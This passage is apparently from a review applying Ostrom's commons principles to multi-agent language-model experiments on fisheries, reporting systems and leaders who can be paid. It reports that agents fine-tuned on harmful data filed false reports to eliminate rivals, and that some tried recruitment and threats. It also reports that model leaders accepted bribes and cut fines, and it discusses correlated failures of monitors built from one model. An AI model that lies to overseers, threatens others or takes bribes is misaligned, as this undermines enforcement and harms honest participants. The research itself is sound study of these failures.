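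The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. A group can then take up to gK/4 each round indefinitely, which is 5 per cent of the lake's capacity in the harsh environment (g = 0.2) and 15 per cent in the rich one (g = 0.6). Every agent eats a fixed amount each round and starves if it runs out, so taking too little is also dangerous.

Gupta and colleagues first used ten simple agents that followed numerical rules. Each agent sometimes inspected a random peer and could punish it for catching more than the group's limit, which left both with less. Agents copied the habits of richer peers, and the limit was the median of their proposals. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 steps, cooperation faded and the stock ran down faster than in runs that kept it. This confirms that the simulation behaves as theory predicts, but it is not evidence about language models. The simulation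 also did not test graduated sanctions, because the penalty did not increase for repeat offences.

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the simple agents with language models, which had to work out the payoffs from experience. These agents proposed norms in plain language, voted for one, and judged for themselves whom to punish. In these runs, the researchers removed the vote, the information about how well peers were doing, or both, but they never switched off punishment. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

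| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and information about peers | About 23 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

(The second figure follows from the overall average of 21 rounds, assuming equal numbers of runs.) Groups whose agents started with selfish norms did especially well with only a vote, lasting 38 rounds. When given information about successful peers, these agents may have imitated whoever was overfishing. But the vote did not help every model. GPT-4o groups with only a vote lasted 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.

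Voting may have helped because it gave agents a say in the rules, which would support Ostrom's principle that users should have one. But a vote also puts a clear rule into every agent's prompt, and language models may benefit from that regardless of who made the rule. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give some groups a rule that another group had voted for. *Internal vs. External* gives a reason to doubt the first explanation, since its agents did better under rules from an automated search than under rules they had written themselves.

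### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study, tested language-model agents that shared a fishery. A single greedy outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. The study then let agents vote on sanctions. If a majority agreed, the offender's catch was immediately returned to the lake. This improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs per condition. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later was less effective.

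Timing matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles each round until it reaches that limit. The lake starts full, four agents take 10 tonnes each and an outsider takes 50, which leaves 10 tonnes.

| Response to the outsider | Stock at the start of the next round |
|---|---|
| None | 20 tonnes |
| Expel the outsider | 20 tonnes |
| Return the catch one round late | 70 tonnes |
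| Return the catch at once | 100 tonnes |

After an expulsion, the remaining agents would have to stop fishing for three rounds for the lake to refill. Returning the catch at once undoes the damage before it grows.

Restitution is a weak deterrent, though. It takes away only what the offender gained, so an offender with even a small chance of escaping the vote still gains on average. The improvement therefore probably came from protecting the lake rather than from deterring the outsider.

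This result matches two of Ostrom's principles in part. The sanction grows with the seriousness of the offence, since a larger catch means a larger loss, but it doesn't grow with repetition. The vote also settles the matter quickly and within the group. The sanction is less drastic than expelling a peer, which the agents in Rehm's fishing experiment hardly ever agreed to. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues call one of Ostrom's design principles restorative justice and argue that it helps inexperienced human groups enforce rules more wisely.

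The students in Ostrom's laboratory experiments had made a promise to one another, and a rude remark was often enough to enforce it. The outsider had made no such promise, which may explain why social pressure failed to restrain it. Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, did partly restrain the outsider by talking to it, so the outcome also depends on which model is talking. A group that relies on conversation needs members who respond to it, whereas a vote that returns the catch works even on those who don't.

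### False reports

In the experiments with votes and fines, the agents could see what their peers had done. In larger systems, someone has to report violations and may lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated environments, each with 15 rounds and written norms based on real policies.

| Environment | What agents compete for | Source of the norms | Number of agents |
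|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from simulated users for their posts | Meta's advertising rules | 16 to 64 |
| Chatbot services | Users' preference between two answers | OpenAI's usage policies | 16 to 64 |
| Fishing | Fish from a shared lake | A United Nations code for fisheries | 4 to 20 |

Any agent could report another. Under the simplest system, a reported agent was removed immediately and earned nothing for the rest of the run.

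Half of the agents in each group were good and half were bad, and all ran the same Qwen model. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training the model further on harmful advice and insecure code, because earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. They made others by prompting the model with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly abusing the reporting system.

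The retrained agents broke the norms more often than the good agents, although their training had nothing to do with marketing or fishing. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports. Only the retrained agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to get rid of competitors, and a few tried to recruit others or threaten rivals. The system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Reporting compliant agents is antisocial punishment, and the agents had a motive for it because a compliant rival takes as many customers as a dishonest one.

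In the fishing environment, most of the retrained agents' reports were accurate. An agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. A monitor whose livelihood depends on the resource has a reason to accuse the right people, which helps explain why monitoring by users worked in Ostrom's communities. But the explanation has limits, because the agents that Ye and Steinhardt told to win aggressively but did not retrain accused one another so freely that the fishing groups collapsed within three rounds.

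The number of agents had no clear effect on the rate of false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, but more retraining on bad data increased the rate.

### Penalties that grow with each false report

Ye and Steinhardt tried four ways to repair the system. In all of them, a small language model checked an accused agent's recent actions before removing it.

- Checked verifies every report but does nothing to agents that file false ones.
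- Backfire also removes any agent whose report turns out to be false.
- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score and pays less attention to reports from unreliable agents.
- EscRepVote does the same, but lowers the score by more with each further false report.

The score is an estimate of how likely an agent's next report is to be true. If v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, f the number it rejected, and w a weight on false reports, the EscRepVote score is

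$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + w\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

RepVote replaces the last term with just f. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3 under both. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the checker runs a check once the total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough. The table shows what happens to an agent that has filed only false reports, with w set to 3.

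| False reports so far | RepVote score | EscRepVote score | Such reports needed for a check (EscRepVote) | Accurate reports needed to recover (RepVote) | Accurate reports needed to recover (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 7 | 6 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can keep a usable score indefinitely by mixing some accurate reports with its false ones. EscRepVote prevents this by raising the penalty with each lie, so each one takes more honest reports to offset than the last.

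To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each one removed violators without removing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the system did no better than random removal. They combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent, for 12 settings.

| System | Marketing, retrained agents | Chatbots, retrained agents | Fishing, retrained agents | Worst of all 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
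| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it used less computation for checking than Checked did. This is close to Ostrom's principle that resolving conflicts should take few resources, although the accused agent cannot reply or appeal.

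The comparison between Backfire and EscRepVote comes nearest to a test of graduated sanctions. Both penalise false reporters, but Backfire expels them at once, while EscRepVote gradually takes away their influence. Backfire did better in five settings, all with agents whose prompts pointed them towards abusing the reporting system, and EscRepVote did better in the other seven. This is roughly what one would expect, since a harsh first penalty works well against determined liars but also expels good agents that make an honest mistake.

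This is limited support for Ostrom, because the penalties escalate only for false reporters. An agent that breaks a norm still faces removal at its first confirmed offence. The results also measure how accurately each system sorted agents, not whether any agent improved after a penalty. Ostrom's mild fines are meant to get offenders to follow the rules again, while Ye and Steinhardt's system mostly excludes them. A closer test would give violators a warning, then a small fine, and count how many reoffend.

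### An enforcer that accepts payments

Another way to prevent false accusations is to let only one trusted agent punish. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) examined what happens when the others can pay that agent. The study ran 4,320 public goods games with five players, 15 rounds and 10 points per player each round. One player, the leader, could fine the others from a separate budget and lost nothing by doing so, so second-order free-riding was not a problem.

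In some games, members could offer the leader points along with a private message. The leader could accept the points and still impose a fine. When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles, free-riders that offered points received much smaller fines, whatever the leader's instructions. The table shows the average fines in games where nobody else could see the offers.

| Leader's instructions | Free-rider offers nothing | Free-rider offers a payment |
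|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose every point in the pot returns half a point to each player, one of the three rates in the study. A player that keeps all 10 points gains 5. With a leader that maximises its own earnings, the usual fine of 7.7 makes this a bad choice. If the player offers the leader 1 point and then pays a fine of 1.8, it is still 2.2 points ahead. (The averages mix games with different budgets and rates of return, and members chose for themselves when to offer, so part of the gap may have other causes.)

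Allowing payments lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 5.5 to 8.4 per cent. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered payments. But when their leaders were told only to maximise their own earnings, the leaders fined members more heavily once payments were possible, contributions fell, and the groups earned 11.5 per cent less.

Baltaji and Varshney found that publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines often made things worse. When they added a player that always contributed nothing and offered the leader one point, publication lowered group earnings by 4.5 to 15.2 per cent in five of the six combinations of model and instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna members could now see that offering the leader points worked, and made 9 to 16 times as many offers. Without the added player, publication helped in one case, raising earnings by 9 per cent in Claude groups whose leader put the group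 first.

Under Ostrom's principle, monitors should answer to the users, and these leaders did not. The members could watch a leader take payments but could not overrule or replace it. Publication showed conditional cooperators that others were cheating and getting away with it, whereas a public fine shows them that cheaters are punished. Giving members the power to vote a leader out would be a better test of the principle. Baltaji and Varshney cite work by Ryan Faulkner and colleagues in which elected leaders improved the welfare of groups of agents. They also cite a study in which candidates used private channels to make deals during elections.

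### Shared history and lasting stakes

The most serious objection to applying Ostrom's principles to AI agents is that the communities she studied were very different from a group of software agents. The villagers of Törbel knew one another's families, expected to graze the same pasture for the rest of their lives, and hoped to pass their rights on to their children. A group of AI agents often consists of copies of one model that interact for 15 rounds and remember nothing afterwards. Ostrom observed that successful commons tend to limit membership to people who live nearby permanently and have a long-term interest in the resource.

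The lack of shared history is probably the weaker part of the objection. The students in Ostrom's laboratory had no established community either, yet they agreed on limits, scolded cheats and earned close to the maximum. They did bring norms about keeping promises from ordinary life, but language models have been trained on a great deal of writing about such norms, and agents told to follow a rule often do so without any penalty. The agents lack a record of how their particular partners have behaved, but software can supply one more easily than a village can.

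The villagers' stakes are harder to reproduce among agents. An agent excluded in the last round of a 15-round game loses nothing, whereas a villager excluded in Törbel would have lost a livelihood. An agent's concern for its points comes from its prompt, so a different prompt could remove it. The people or companies that operate the agents have lasting stakes, so a fine on the operator may be the closest equivalent to a fine on a villager.

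Graduated sanctions depend on knowing who has offended before, and an AI agent may be able to change its identity more easily than a villager can. Under EscRepVote, an agent with three false reports needs 36 accurate ones to recover its score, but if its operator can register it again under a new name, it starts at 2/3 with a clean record. A group of agents may therefore need to establish clear boundaries, the first of Ostrom's principles, before applying the others. The group could tie each identity to a known operator, require a deposit, or give newcomers so little influence that an agent would do better to keep a damaged reputation than to start again.

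Copies of one model also share blind spots. If five independent monitors each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies that fail on the same cases will all miss it one time in five. Similarly, a payment that corrupts one GPT-5.6 Luna leader will probably corrupt the next. A village can replace a corrupt guard with an honest neighbour, but replacing a monitor in a group of agents may make no difference unless the group has monitors built on different models.
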